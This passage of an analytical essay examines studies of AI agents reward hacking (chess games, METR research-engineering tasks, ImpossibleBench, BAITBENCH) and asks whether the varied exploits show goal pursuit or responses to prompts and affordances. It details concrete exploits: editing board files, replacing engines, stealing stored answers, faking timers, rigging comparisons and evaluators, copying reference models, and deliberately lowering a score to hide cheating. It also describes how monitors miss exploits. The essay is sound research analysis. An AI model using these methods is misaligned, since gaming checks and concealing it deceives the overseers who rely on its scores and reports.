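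These rates are stronger evidence than Palisade's that an agent will choose an exploit over honest work. Agents that played fairly in Palisade's games were almost certain to lose, whereas the agents here faced a difficult puzzle that could be solved honestly, although some may have been unable to solve it.

The definition of cheating is also tighter. It excludes looking through the files and plans that the agent never carries out, and it doesn't list odd moves. But Phan and colleagues put engine requests and edits to the game's or the opponent's files under one label, and they give each game a single verdict however many times the agent cheats. An agent that edited the position, failed, reset the game and then asked an engine for help would look the same in the results as one that asked for help at the start. The tasks allow up to six resets, so the full records of the games may well contain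 such sequences, but readers can't identify them from the published rates.

### Whether one agent took several routes

Premise 1 requires the same agent to reach the same end by different routes. In Palisade's experiment, honest play never led to a win, so those games can show at most that an agent chose among exploits.

The evidence that a model chose among exploits is strongest for o1-preview. Klein reports that it ran a second copy of Stockfish, replaced the one it was playing against and overwrote the board. Since one model used all three exploits, this suggests that it had more than one route available. But Palisade also varied the wording of its prompt, and Klein doesn't say which prompts led to which exploits or how often each occurred. The model may have used each exploit in response to different wording, or it may have used one in almost every hack and the other two once each.

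The word "reach" is also a problem, because o1-preview tried several routes to a win but may have reached it by only one. It succeeded in only 6% of trials, so 300 trials would have produced about 18 wins. TIME describes a game in which the agent edited the position and its opponent resigned, and nothing in the press accounts rules out that all the other wins came the same way.

The evidence is weaker still for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Klein reports that, after hints from the researchers, "they" sometimes replaced Stockfish and sometimes changed the position. Each model may have done both, or one may have replaced Stockfish while the other changed the position.

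The figures for o3 suggest that it strongly favoured one exploit. If 84% of its hacks were attempts to rewrite the board, two hacks picked at random would both be such attempts about 70% of the time. A report that o3 once did something else would be only anecdotal evidence of variety. Summerfield and colleagues warn about such anecdotes, using the example of Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The story impressed many people, but Washoe's researchers had no estimate of how often such an apt pair of signs would occur by chance. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that reports of striking behaviour include how often it occurred and under what circumstances. For the chess exploits, that would mean a count for each model, each prompt and each route.

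So far, the evidence gives premise 1 some support for o1-preview and very little for any other chess agent. This weak support is not evidence that the agents lacked a goal, because an agent whose goal is a recorded win has no reason to replace the engine if editing one file is enough. Because o3 strongly preferred editing the board, the stored position is the obvious route to block in a substitution test of that model.

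## Research-engineering tasks: different exploits for a high score

The chess researchers mostly counted hacks without sorting them by route. METR's June 2025 post on reward hacking explains what several exploits changed, so their routes are easier to tell apart. METR's tasks also have numerical scores, so an exploit can give an agent a score that no honest solution could reach.

### RE-Bench and HCAST

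The exploits come from two sets of tasks. One is RE-Bench, which has seven machine learning research tasks that should each take a human expert about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) groups these seven by what the agent has to improve.

Two of the tasks are about speed. In one, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, that is, trains an existing model a little further. In the other, it must write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, that calculates running totals over a very long list of numbers.

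Three tasks involve predicting text well. In one, the agent repairs a model with scrambled word representations. In another, it uses small training runs to work out how best to train a larger model, and in the third, it builds a model from a restricted set of operations. The other two tasks are to turn the old model GPT-2 into a chatbot and to write software that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming contest problems in Rust.

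The score on the two speed tasks is the logarithm of the running time, and lower is better. Cutting the time from 100 seconds to 10 improves the score by as much as cutting it from 10 seconds to 1. The logarithm falls without limit as the time approaches zero, so an agent that makes its program appear to take almost no time gets an extremely good score.

HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, is a larger and more varied set. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, which take people from a minute to 30 hours and cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 1, and many tasks allow only those two values. In both sets, the code that calculates the score runs in the task environment.

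### How METR found the exploits

On RE-Bench, METR first read by hand the runs whose scores looked too high. It found exploits in three kinds of task, then read every run of OpenAI's o3 on those tasks. It found far more exploits this way, because many attempts had failed and so had not produced high scores. The failures matter as much as the successes for studying equifinality, since they may include routes that the agent tried and abandoned.

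On HCAST, an exploit and an honest solution can both score 1, so METR couldn't find cheating by looking for high scores. Instead, it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the runs, point out suspected cheating and estimate how likely it was to be intentional. People then reviewed the flagged runs.

METR compared the monitor with the check for high scores on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five exploits. Both methods found two of them, the monitor alone found two, and the check for high scores alone found one. The formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two overlapping samples gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 exploits here, which suggests that both methods missed one. But the formula assumes that the methods miss exploits independently. Both would miss a failed exploit that was also hard to recognise, and METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

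Human review is necessary because exploits are rare on most tasks. In METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts with labels for cheating and other behaviour, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. METR had found exploits in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs. At those rates, a monitor checking 1,000 runs would flag about six of the seven exploits, along with some 50 honest runs.

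Monitors also miss exploits that a person would spot at once. In one run from the collection, an agent asked to speed up a kernel altered the scoring code's clock so that only a thousandth of the real time seemed to pass. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and credited the agent with legitimate improvements. If monitors recognise some kinds of exploit more easily than others, the exploits they find will give a distorted picture of which kinds agents use.

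### What the exploits acted on

One of o3's exploits was on the kernel task. The scoring code had already calculated the correct answer to compare with o3's. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the scoring code's memory for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the step that makes the timer wait until the graphics processor has finished, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

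In a second example, o3 interfered with the comparison. Its program calculated nothing and returned a nearly empty object that counted as equal to anything the scoring code compared it with, so the check passed.

In the third example, a programming contest task, o3 was supposed to help GPT-3.5 solve the problems. Instead, o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reported success, then submitted the same trivial program for every problem.

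METR's transcript collection includes another exploit on the fine-tuning task, by an unnamed AI model. The agent was supposed to train a model faster than the original script did, with nearly the same result. It skipped the training and submitted the reference model, which the scoring code used for comparison, as its own.

| Task | Agent | What the exploit acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | o3 | The stored answer and the timing |
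| Probably the kernel | o3 | The comparison of results |
| Kernel | Not named | The clock |
| Programming contest | o3 | The evaluator |
| Fine-tuning script | Not named | The reference model, used as a stored answer |

The two parts of the first row did different jobs in the same run, so they aren't alternative routes to a high score. A kernel scores well only if its answer is correct and its time is short. Taking the stored answer provided a correct answer, and disabling the wait shortened the measured time. Taking the stored answer and corrupting the comparison are alternatives, because either one gets a program past the correctness check.

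In notes inside the first program, o3 wrote that the program should turn the timing step back on and do the real calculation if it couldn't find the stored answer. So o3 had prepared honest work as a fallback, whereas an engineer supplied the fallback in the earlier example of a house with two heaters. This is some evidence that o3 chose its methods with the score in mind, but it isn't strong evidence, because programmers routinely write code to handle missing data, and o3 has learned from a great deal of such code. The program also had to work outside the scoring code, where there was no stored answer.

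In the programming contest, o3 noted that its first replacement for the evaluator was incompatible with the way the scoring code called it, then wrote a compatible version. Its persistence with the same route is not evidence against goal pursuit. That route still led to a high score after a small repair, so an agent pursuing that score had no reason to look for another.

### Variety between tasks and within one task

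Most of this variety is between tasks. In the contest, o3 could replace the evaluator, and in the kernel task it could find a stored answer, so the difference between those two exploits may come from the tasks. This variety is only slightly better evidence of a goal than a list of exploits by different models.

The two kernel examples may be stronger evidence. METR doesn't name the task in the second, but o3's description mentions a calculation on a graphics processor, a check of every element and a running time of about zero milliseconds. These details fit the kernel task much better than any of the other six. If it is the kernel task, o3 got past the same check in one run by taking the answer and in another by corrupting the comparison. The task alone can't explain that difference, although chance could. METR published these runs as examples, so they don't show how often o3 took either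 route.

Altering the clock would be a third way to get a high score on the kernel task, but another model may have done it. It therefore shows only that the task had at least one more exploit.

METR saw o3 eventually hack in every run of one RE-Bench task, which makes that task the obvious place to look for different routes to a high score. METR's post doesn't name the task in its text, but *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, identifies the fine-tuning task as the one with a hacking rate of almost 100%. In the replication, a language model acting as judge classed all ten of o3's runs on that task as hacks.

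One very easy exploit in the fine-tuning task is to copy the reference model. A solution is valid if its weights, the numbers that make up the model, differ from the reference model's by a total of less than 5.3. A copy has a difference of zero and takes almost no time to make. In one of the replication's runs, o3 wrote that real training was "unnecessary for scoring", which would fit copying the reference model and tampering with the timer equally well.

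METR's published accounts don't establish whether o3 used one route or several in these runs. METR reports that o3 hacked every time but doesn't tally the hacks by target, and the replication records a single verdict for each run. METR has put full transcripts online, which someone could sort by route.

If o3 took several routes to a high score, the task couldn't explain the variety, but if it copied the reference model every time, the result would be as ambiguous as its preference for editing the chess board.

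METR's word "eventually" implies that at least some runs contained other work before the exploit. An agent might try to speed up the training honestly, make little progress and then switch to copying the reference model. An agent that noticed the reference model only after an hour of reading files would produce a similar transcript. The order of events and the scores the agent saw along the way would help to tell these cases apart.

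One control for a substitution test is to ask the agent to use the remaining exploit, but this may be difficult to carry out. When METR compiled its transcript collection, it found that prompting models to reward hack deliberately "did not work very well". An agent that fails to use an exploit on request may therefore still be able to use it.

### Whether o3 recognised its exploits as cheating

METR asked o3 whether one of the plans it had produced adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no 10 times out of 10. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere above about 70%, but o3 could clearly recognise that this plan was not what the user wanted. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes.

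It is hard to argue that o3 simply misunderstood the task when it followed the first plan. With the others, it may have misread the task or judged its own work too generously. METR had a similar difficulty with the RE-Bench task that restricts which operations a model may use. Agents often broke the restriction, but METR left the task out of its count because the agents might have forgotten the rule.

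METR asked its question after o3 had made the plan, so the answer shows that o3 could judge the plan, but not that it had done so when choosing it. Evidence about the earlier stage comes from a pilot in which OpenAI ran METR's classifier on o3's written reasoning for 2,752 past queries. OpenAI gave METR the 15 cases that the classifier rated most suspicious and ten random others. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed reward hacking, in much the same terms as o3's visible output. So o3 was at least considering exploits in its reasoning, whether or not it regarded them as wrong.

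Awareness that a behaviour is unwelcome doesn't show that an agent is pursuing a goal. People who bite their nails usually know they shouldn't, and a model could similarly recognise a trained habit as unwelcome and still follow it. METR's attempts to discourage the behaviour by rewording the prompt are better evidence about whether o3 is pursuing a goal than its assessment of a finished plan.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and offers bonuses for good results, so they too have a reason to cheat. Yet METR knew of only one person who had cheated in the way the models did. Kwa and colleagues count 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, but METR doesn't say how many attempts its comparison covers.

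The comparison is less favourable to people than it looks. METR points out that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did so. Starting the clock late changes the measured time, so by the definition used here it is a timing exploit like o3's. METR also recorded the HCAST participants' screens and audio to prevent cheating, so the participants knew that someone might check. Those who didn't cheat may still have wanted the bonus, since someone can want a high score and reject some ways of getting it. An agent that avoids exploits may also be pursuing a high score.

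### Newer models and harder tasks

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR also tested public models. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task, once the task was hard enough.

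80,000 Hours doesn't name the task, but it was probably MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it must also write the new program in a different programming language. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, from standard Unix tools to bioinformatics software. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests that the agent hasn't seen.

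80,000 Hours describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but tried to make its version secretly run the original and return its output. This exploit would suit such a task because the original's output is the standard of correctness, so it would work even on unseen tests. An 80% rate could therefore consist almost entirely of this one exploit. Without a count of each exploit, the figure shows that Opus 4.6 often tried to cheat, but not that it tried varied ways of cheating.

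80,000 Hours explains that cheating reaches such high rates only when tasks are very hard or impossible. Honest work can also earn a high score, but not when the task is too hard. An agent pursuing the score should then turn to exploits more often, which is the pattern METR observed. This is similar to a substitution test, but with weaker controls. Harder tasks may also keep agents working longer, giving them more time to come across an exploit, and agents may take a hopeless task as a sign that the user expects a trick.

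In one run, Opus 4.6 changed its method after a specific failure. It was told to use GPT-3.5 through an account for which it had the password, but the account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 acknowledged that the task called for GPT-3.5, then noted that the scoring code checked only the outputs, searched online for a free model and used that instead. This resembles the frog under the jar more closely than any of the o3 examples do, because the original method had stopped working and, as far as the description of the run shows, no file or error message pointed to the replacement. But this is a single run, and looking for another provider is a common response when an account runs out of credit. Opus 4.6 may have met that situation many times in training.

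In another case, an agent that had obtained the answer key deliberately made its submission worse because it reasoned that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. An agent that wanted only the highest possible score wouldn't do that, so this one's goal may have been a good score that looked honest, or the approval of whoever read the results. Two exploits that both raise a score may therefore serve different goals.

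Collections of such cases make agents look more varied than they are, because an unusual exploit is more interesting than another copy of a familiar one. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and selected the 18 incidents it considered most interesting. The selection suits METR's purpose of examining how far agents would go, but it can't show how often any agent switches to a different exploit.

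METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

These exploits may be less different than they sound. In both, the model obtained information it was not supposed to have, and METR doesn't describe either as altering the scoring. If the tests and the expected answer count as one target, hidden information about the grading, then the model used the same kind of exploit twice. Even if they count as separate targets, the model used the exploits on different tasks, which may explain the difference.

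The cheating was common enough to upset METR's main measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

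METR calculated h for GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The large gap between the first and last suggests that much of the cheating was on long tasks, where turning failures into successes moves the curve most. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, so every attempt on those tasks must have involved cheating. Those tasks would suit a substitution test once METR had sorted the attempts by route.

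## How far the prompt and the environment suggest the exploit

An agent can forge a chess position only if the position is stored in a file it can edit. In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), the psychologist James J. Gibson named such possibilities affordances. He defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes".

An affordance depends on the animal as well as its surroundings. A ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a small child. Gibson wrote that an affordance "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer". Similarly, an agent can use an editable position file to forge a win only if it understands how the file describes the board.

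One object can have many affordances. Gibson's example is a stone, which can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer. Similarly, an agent can read the position file to see where the pieces stand, or rewrite it to move them.

The rival explanation of the varied exploits is that each agent used the exploit its environment presented. On this view, Palisade's agents edited the chess position because they could, and o3 took a stored answer in one of METR's tasks because it was available. The exploits would then vary because the environments had different security holes, and this variety would not be evidence that the agents had a purpose.

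This explanation does not require a hidden goal, and it fits the way a language model continues a text to suit what came before. It predicts that changing the wording or the display will change an agent's behaviour a great deal, and that agents shown the same display will tend to use the same exploit.

### The wording of the chess task

Palisade's two-sentence instruction told its agents that their task was "to win" against a "powerful" chess engine and that they should submit moves by running a script. It then told them to "take a look around", start a game and play as Black.

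"To win" specifies a result but not a method. "Powerful" correctly suggests that ordinary play will fail. "Take a look around" matters most for what the agent discovers it can do, because an agent that looks around finds the game's files, which it might never have learned about if it had gone straight to its first move.

Palisade went further in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the task. It called the task "immutable" and told the agent to "revise methods based on actual results" and stay focused on the main objective. This closely matches James's description of Romeo, whose end is fixed but whose path can change. An agent that gave up on honest moves and turned to the files was following Palisade's general advice, so the switch is poor evidence that the agent would change methods without being told to.

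Other parts of the prompt favour honest chess. The only method it mentions is the script for submitting moves, and it does not mention editing a file or weakening the engine. The system prompt also recommends trying straightforward approaches first.

The rules of chess are also so well known that people who ask a friend to beat a strong player don't add that rearranging the pieces is forbidden. Any large language model's training data includes these rules many times over, so the prompt didn't need to repeat them. The Claude models, which had the same prompt and access to the same files as o3, played normally.

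The prompt and the files are therefore not enough to produce the exploit, and something about the model matters too. It can't just be ability, at least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did exploit the game when Palisade's researchers gave it hints. But this result is also consistent with the rival explanation. Since an affordance depends on the observer, o3 may simply respond more to the cues than the Claude models do, without pursuing a goal. Comparing models can't settle whether o3 has a stronger goal or a weaker resistance to suggestion, so it is more informative to vary the wording of the prompt for a single model.

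### Rewording the chess task

Researchers who adapted Palisade's experiment later in 2025 varied the prompt by adding a single sentence. In one version they asked the agent not to cheat, and in another they asked it to win at all costs. The table gives the percentage of runs that were hacks. The figures in brackets are for unclear runs, which stopped at a plan or a hint.

| Model | Original prompt | "Please don't cheat" | "Please win at all costs" |
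|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72% (10%) | 12% (24%) | 76% (22%) |
| o1-preview | 16% (22%) | 0% (0%) | 41% (39%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% (almost none) | 0% (almost none) | 4% (40%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% (almost none) | 0% (almost none) | 0% (27%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% (almost none) | 0% (almost none) | 0% (0%) |

Adding "Please don't cheat" to the prompt eliminated five-sixths of o3's hacks and all of o1-preview's, although every file stayed where it was. The drop suggests that the prompt matters, but the instruction also changed the user's request from a win to a fair win, so an agent trying to give the user what they wanted would stop hacking too. The result mainly counts against the idea that the agents want a recorded win whatever anyone says, but doesn't rule it out, because o3 still hacked in 12% of runs. In one of these, o3 worked out that the game accepted whatever position was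 in the file, and wrote in a position from which it could give checkmate on the next move.

Asking the two OpenAI models to win at all costs more than doubled o1-preview's hacking rate but raised o3's by only four percentage points. Even without that instruction, o3 behaved almost as if it had received it. The researchers suggested that heavy training on automatically scored tasks could make future models behave this way, because doing so earns more reward on average.

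Claude Opus 4 never hacked under the same pressure, but 27% of its runs count as planning or hinting because it mentioned weaknesses in the game's software as a possibility. So Opus 4 could notice a possible exploit and be strongly encouraged to use it, yet not do so.

The noughts and crosses experiment in *Winning at All Cost* varied the wording more widely. There was no real game, so the models only stated what they would do. Every version of the prompt described the same files and listed the same possible actions. With no system prompt, all three models chose a legal move every time. When the system prompt said that the aim was to win, o1 and R1 still did so, but o3-mini proposed editing a file in 6% of its replies. When the system prompt said that the agent always finds "a creative way to win, even when it looks hopeless", the models proposed edits in 63% to 81% of replies.

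The description of editable files and the aim of winning had little effect here until the prompt hinted that something unusual was called for. This is good evidence that a prompt's wording can make a model willing to use an exploit.

The rival explanation accounts less well for the results of another prompt, which told the models never to consider a move that would lead to losing. Under this prompt they chose to leave the game in 51% to 66% of replies, which none of them did under any other prompt, and they almost never proposed an edit. Leaving avoids a loss but can't produce a win, so the models chose a route that suited the new aim, although the files were the same. A sceptic could answer that a ban on losing moves comes close to suggesting an exit, since every legal move looked bad. The new aim also didn't require leaving, because editing the board would have avoided a loss just as well.

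### Rewording a research-engineering task

METR tried the same kind of rewording on the task of speeding up a fine-tuning script, where o3 cheated most often. It ran o3 20 times with each of five prompts and counted the runs in which o3's first reply described a plan to hack. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate under each prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack | Rate | Plausible true rate |
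|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Use the intended methods | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| The work will help medical research | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |

The order of these rates is weak evidence that the wording mattered, because the samples are small. The rate was higher when the prompt asked for the intended methods, but the difference between 16 and 19 out of 20 could easily be due to chance. If the wording had no effect, a gap at least as wide as the largest one, between 19 and 14, would still occur about 9% of the time, and picking the widest of ten possible comparisons makes it weaker evidence still. With samples this small, METR would probably have noticed a fall from 80% to 35% but would usually have missed a fall to 60%.

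The samples are large enough to rule out an effect like the one in chess, where a request not to cheat removed five-sixths of the hacks. The same reduction here would have left about three runs in 20 with a plan to hack, but METR counted 16. The request could plausibly have changed the rate by up to 25 percentage points in either direction, but could not plausibly have lowered it by 60.

The researchers who reworded the chess prompt got a similar result when they turned the fine-tuning task into a single question. o3 proposed an exploit in 98% of its replies, and asking it not to cheat made very little difference.

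METR doesn't explain why the request failed. The reason may be that cheating at chess is a familiar idea with clear limits, whereas in optimisation a brilliant shortcut can look like a cheat. METR found it surprisingly hard to say what counts as reward hacking. But this can't fully explain the failure, because copying a finished model instead of training one is clearly cheating. o3 may also have treated the medical purpose as fiction, since METR expected the model to recognise that the scenario was contrived.

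A warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification worked much better in the small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. It reduced o3's hacking from ten runs out of ten to three. Chance would produce a difference that large only about three times in 1,000. The hacking returned when the replication instead presented the task as a casual request from a colleague.

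A warning of disqualification, unlike a polite request, attaches a penalty to cheating. A disqualified agent gets no score, so an agent pursuing a score has a reason to heed the warning that it doesn't have to heed "do not cheat". The result fits this explanation well, but it also fits the simpler one that threats are stronger cues than requests, and ten runs of each are too few to tell which is right.

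How much the wording matters also depends on the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming problems so that the tests contradicted the written description. A program that follows the description must fail, so any program that passes has cheated. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On larger software projects, the strict prompt only reduced its cheating from 66% to 54%.

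On those larger projects, Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating much more effectively by giving agents a phrase they could submit to end the task and call for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The researchers had only added an honest way to stop, so every exploit was still available. An agent determined to pass the tests would have had no use for this option, because calling for a human doesn't pass them. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 therefore seems to have depended on the lack of an honest alternative.

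### What the agent can see

METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, in roughly 30% of runs. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which METR suspected had a priming effect.

METR offers two other explanations, that the RE-Bench tasks are harder and that it ran them with a different harness. All three factors differ between the two sets of tasks, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. METR also searched the two sets for exploits in different ways.

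One task may also explain a large part of the gap. If the six RE-Bench tasks that METR counted had equal numbers of runs, the fine-tuning task, with exploits in every run, would contribute about 17 of the 30 percentage points. Seeing the scoring function may encourage cheating but doesn't guarantee it. METR reported no exploits on some RE-Bench tasks whose scoring functions were just as visible, though it read only the highest-scoring runs on those tasks.

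The kernel task is better evidence of the effect of showing a model the files. The researchers who turned the fine-tuning task into a single question did the same with the kernel task and included its files in the question. o3 proposed no exploits, although METR had found them in about 20% of runs when the agent could work on the task at length. The researchers suspected that o3 turns to exploits after honest attempts fail, and it has no chance to try and fail in a single reply.

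Two stronger prompts increased the exploit rate. Asking for the best possible score at all costs raised it from 0% to 16%, and telling o3 to be creative and that it could modify the scoring file raised it to 92%. Stressing the goal had much less effect than suggesting a method. This is some of the best evidence for the rival explanation, although the second prompt also asked for the maximum score and so combined several kinds of encouragement.

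Agents also leave many visible shortcuts alone. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with shortcuts planted in the data. In one task, rows from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up an answer instead of predicting it. This raised the public score but didn't help on a hidden test. Across all tasks, the agents cheated in 57% of runs. The same agent sometimes cheated on one task but not on another with an identical structure.

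Agents often cheated even when nothing marked the exploit. The cheating rate was 82.5% in a task where an identifier marked the rows that came from the same source, and 72.5% in another where the test rows had unmarked near-duplicates in the training data. Some agents may have found the duplicates by accident, by trying standard methods and keeping whichever scored best. But most seem to have understood what they were doing, since six of the seven agents acknowledged the shortcut or questioned their method in the great majority of the runs where they cheated.

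The amount of data mattered more. The agents cheated in 71% of runs with 100 rows and in 48% with 100,000. More data makes honest prediction easier, so an agent trying to get a good score has less need of the shortcut. But this didn't happen in the task with the marked rows, where, according to Prasad and colleagues, the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score regardless of the amount of data. It isn't obvious why cues alone would produce either result. Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only six percentage points.

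Different models cheated in different ways in the same *ImpossibleBench* environment, which would be unexpected if each environment simply displayed its own exploit. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the larger software projects with contradictory tests, they edited the tests at least 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 each used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheats. They edited the tests, rigged the comparison between the program's output and the expected answer, wrote programs that recognised particular tests, or wrote programs that counted how often the tests had called them and changed their answers accordingly.

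The OpenAI models' choice of method also varied with what would work. Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. In the first, they changed one expected answer to a wrong one. A program can pass this version by recognising that input and returning the wrong answer, which is what the OpenAI models did most of the time. In the second, two tests required different answers to the same input. Recognising the input isn't enough to pass both, and the models made much more use of counters and rigged comparisons.

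The two versions displayed much the same files, but different exploits worked in them. This is hard to explain if the displayed files alone determine which exploit a model uses. It is weaker evidence that the models worked out in advance what would succeed, because they had up to ten submissions with feedback and could have found a working exploit by trial and error.

### Watching other agents cheat

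An environment can also contain an example of the exploit. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid gave agents problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test, and forbade them to bypass the tests. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Among those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

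The model and its training were the same throughout, so the difference came from what the agents read. An evaluator who had seen only the agents in the second situation would have thought they were determined to cheat.

The record could have influenced agents by showing them a method or by suggesting that cheating was allowed. Vaid's experiments partly separate the two. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no source attached raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Another experiment showed agents no cheat but added a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. This had a larger effect, raising the number who cheated from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

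That sentence could also change the behaviour of an agent pursuing acceptance, by showing it what the checker rewards. But such an agent should stop using a route that no longer leads to acceptance. When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. The fall suggests that agents took some account of the outcome, but the high rate that remained looks much more like imitation.

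A smaller result suggests the opposite. Vaid showed some agents the work of six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. These agents had no cheat to copy and no sign that anyone would tolerate one, and had learned only that honest work would fail. Yet 14% of them cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Like the frog under the jar, the agents that cheated changed their route because the usual one was closed.

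Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are to such records. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid argues that a lack of skill can't easily explain this, since the model identified the problem every time.

Copying also doesn't explain where the first exploit comes from. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that proved theorems and stored accepted proofs in a shared library. One agent ran into a bug in the checker and worked around it. It then noticed that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which turned an unproved conjecture into a trivial truth without changing its text. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs while browsing the library for good technique. They could see the exploit in the library, whereas the first agent had to discover it.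 A count of all the agents that cheated would include both the agent that discovered the exploit and the many that copied it.

### Clever Hans

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI systems that appear to scheme to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in the early 20th century by answering arithmetic questions with taps of his hoof. His trainer was unknowingly cueing him by breathing out when Hans should stop. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the research runs the same risk, because an AI model does nothing until a researcher prompts it, and the prompt may contain the behaviour the researcher hopes to find.

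They complain that much of this research relies on anecdotes and lacks control conditions. Their best example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind. People often tell the story without mentioning that the researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, though the lie may have been the model's idea.

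They also object to treating perfect behaviour as the baseline. Models are partly random and often confused, so some of their actions will look sinister by accident. Palisade's judging instructions allow for one such case in chess. The position file doesn't exist until a game begins. An agent that looks for it too early gets an error, and may create the file itself to try to repair the game. This tampers with the position, but the agent didn't mean to cheat, and Palisade tells the judge to count it as a misunderstanding.

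The comparison with Hans is only partly fair to the chess experiments. Hans needed no arithmetic because his trainer's breath gave him the whole answer. The word "powerful" gives an agent much less help. The prompt may have made agents willing to cheat, but they still had to find the position file, understand the notation and write a position so bad for Stockfish that it would resign.

A prompt that makes an agent more willing to cheat can raise the number of exploits without determining which ones it uses, so the variety of exploits would still need an explanation. If a prompt, file or record supplies the method, that explains the variety directly. The suggestion to use TaskRabbit, the advice that o3 could modify the scoring file and the cheats in Vaid's shared records all supplied methods. Palisade's prompt mostly affected the agents' willingness to cheat, but "take a look around" also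 sent them to a directory where they could see the possible methods.

The rewording experiments supply some of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They change the wording of the prompt but not the files, which is the right way to find out why agents cheat at all. To find out why agents choose one exploit over another, researchers would also have to vary the files under a fixed prompt.

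### Whether affordances are enough without a goal

The two explanations have so far been presented as alternatives, but evidence for affordances is compatible with a goal, because every goal-directed animal uses affordances. Gibson mentions a chimpanzee behind bars that uses a stick to pull in a banana. The stick would serve equally well as a club, but the chimpanzee uses it as a rake because the banana is out of reach. The presence of the stick doesn't show that the chimpanzee had no goal. *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* likewise describes affordances as options from which an animal selects to fulfil its current goal.

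An agent pursuing a win would also have to use whatever was available on the computer. It couldn't replace an engine that ran on a machine it had no access to. Both explanations therefore predict a close match between exploits and environments. The disagreement is over whether the options available in the environment could have produced the behaviour without the agent having any goal.

*Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* discusses a proposal by Withagen and colleagues that some affordances invite an action as well as making it possible, and that an animal's behaviour is partly a response to these invitations. On their account, whether an affordance invites action depends on the relation between the agent and its environment.

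The psychologist Kurt Lewin had earlier made a similar suggestion about objects that seem to call for a certain behaviour. *Designing Smart Objects to Support Affording Situations* explains that, for Lewin, the strength of this effect depends partly on the person's motivation, whereas Gibson held that affordances don't vary with motivation.

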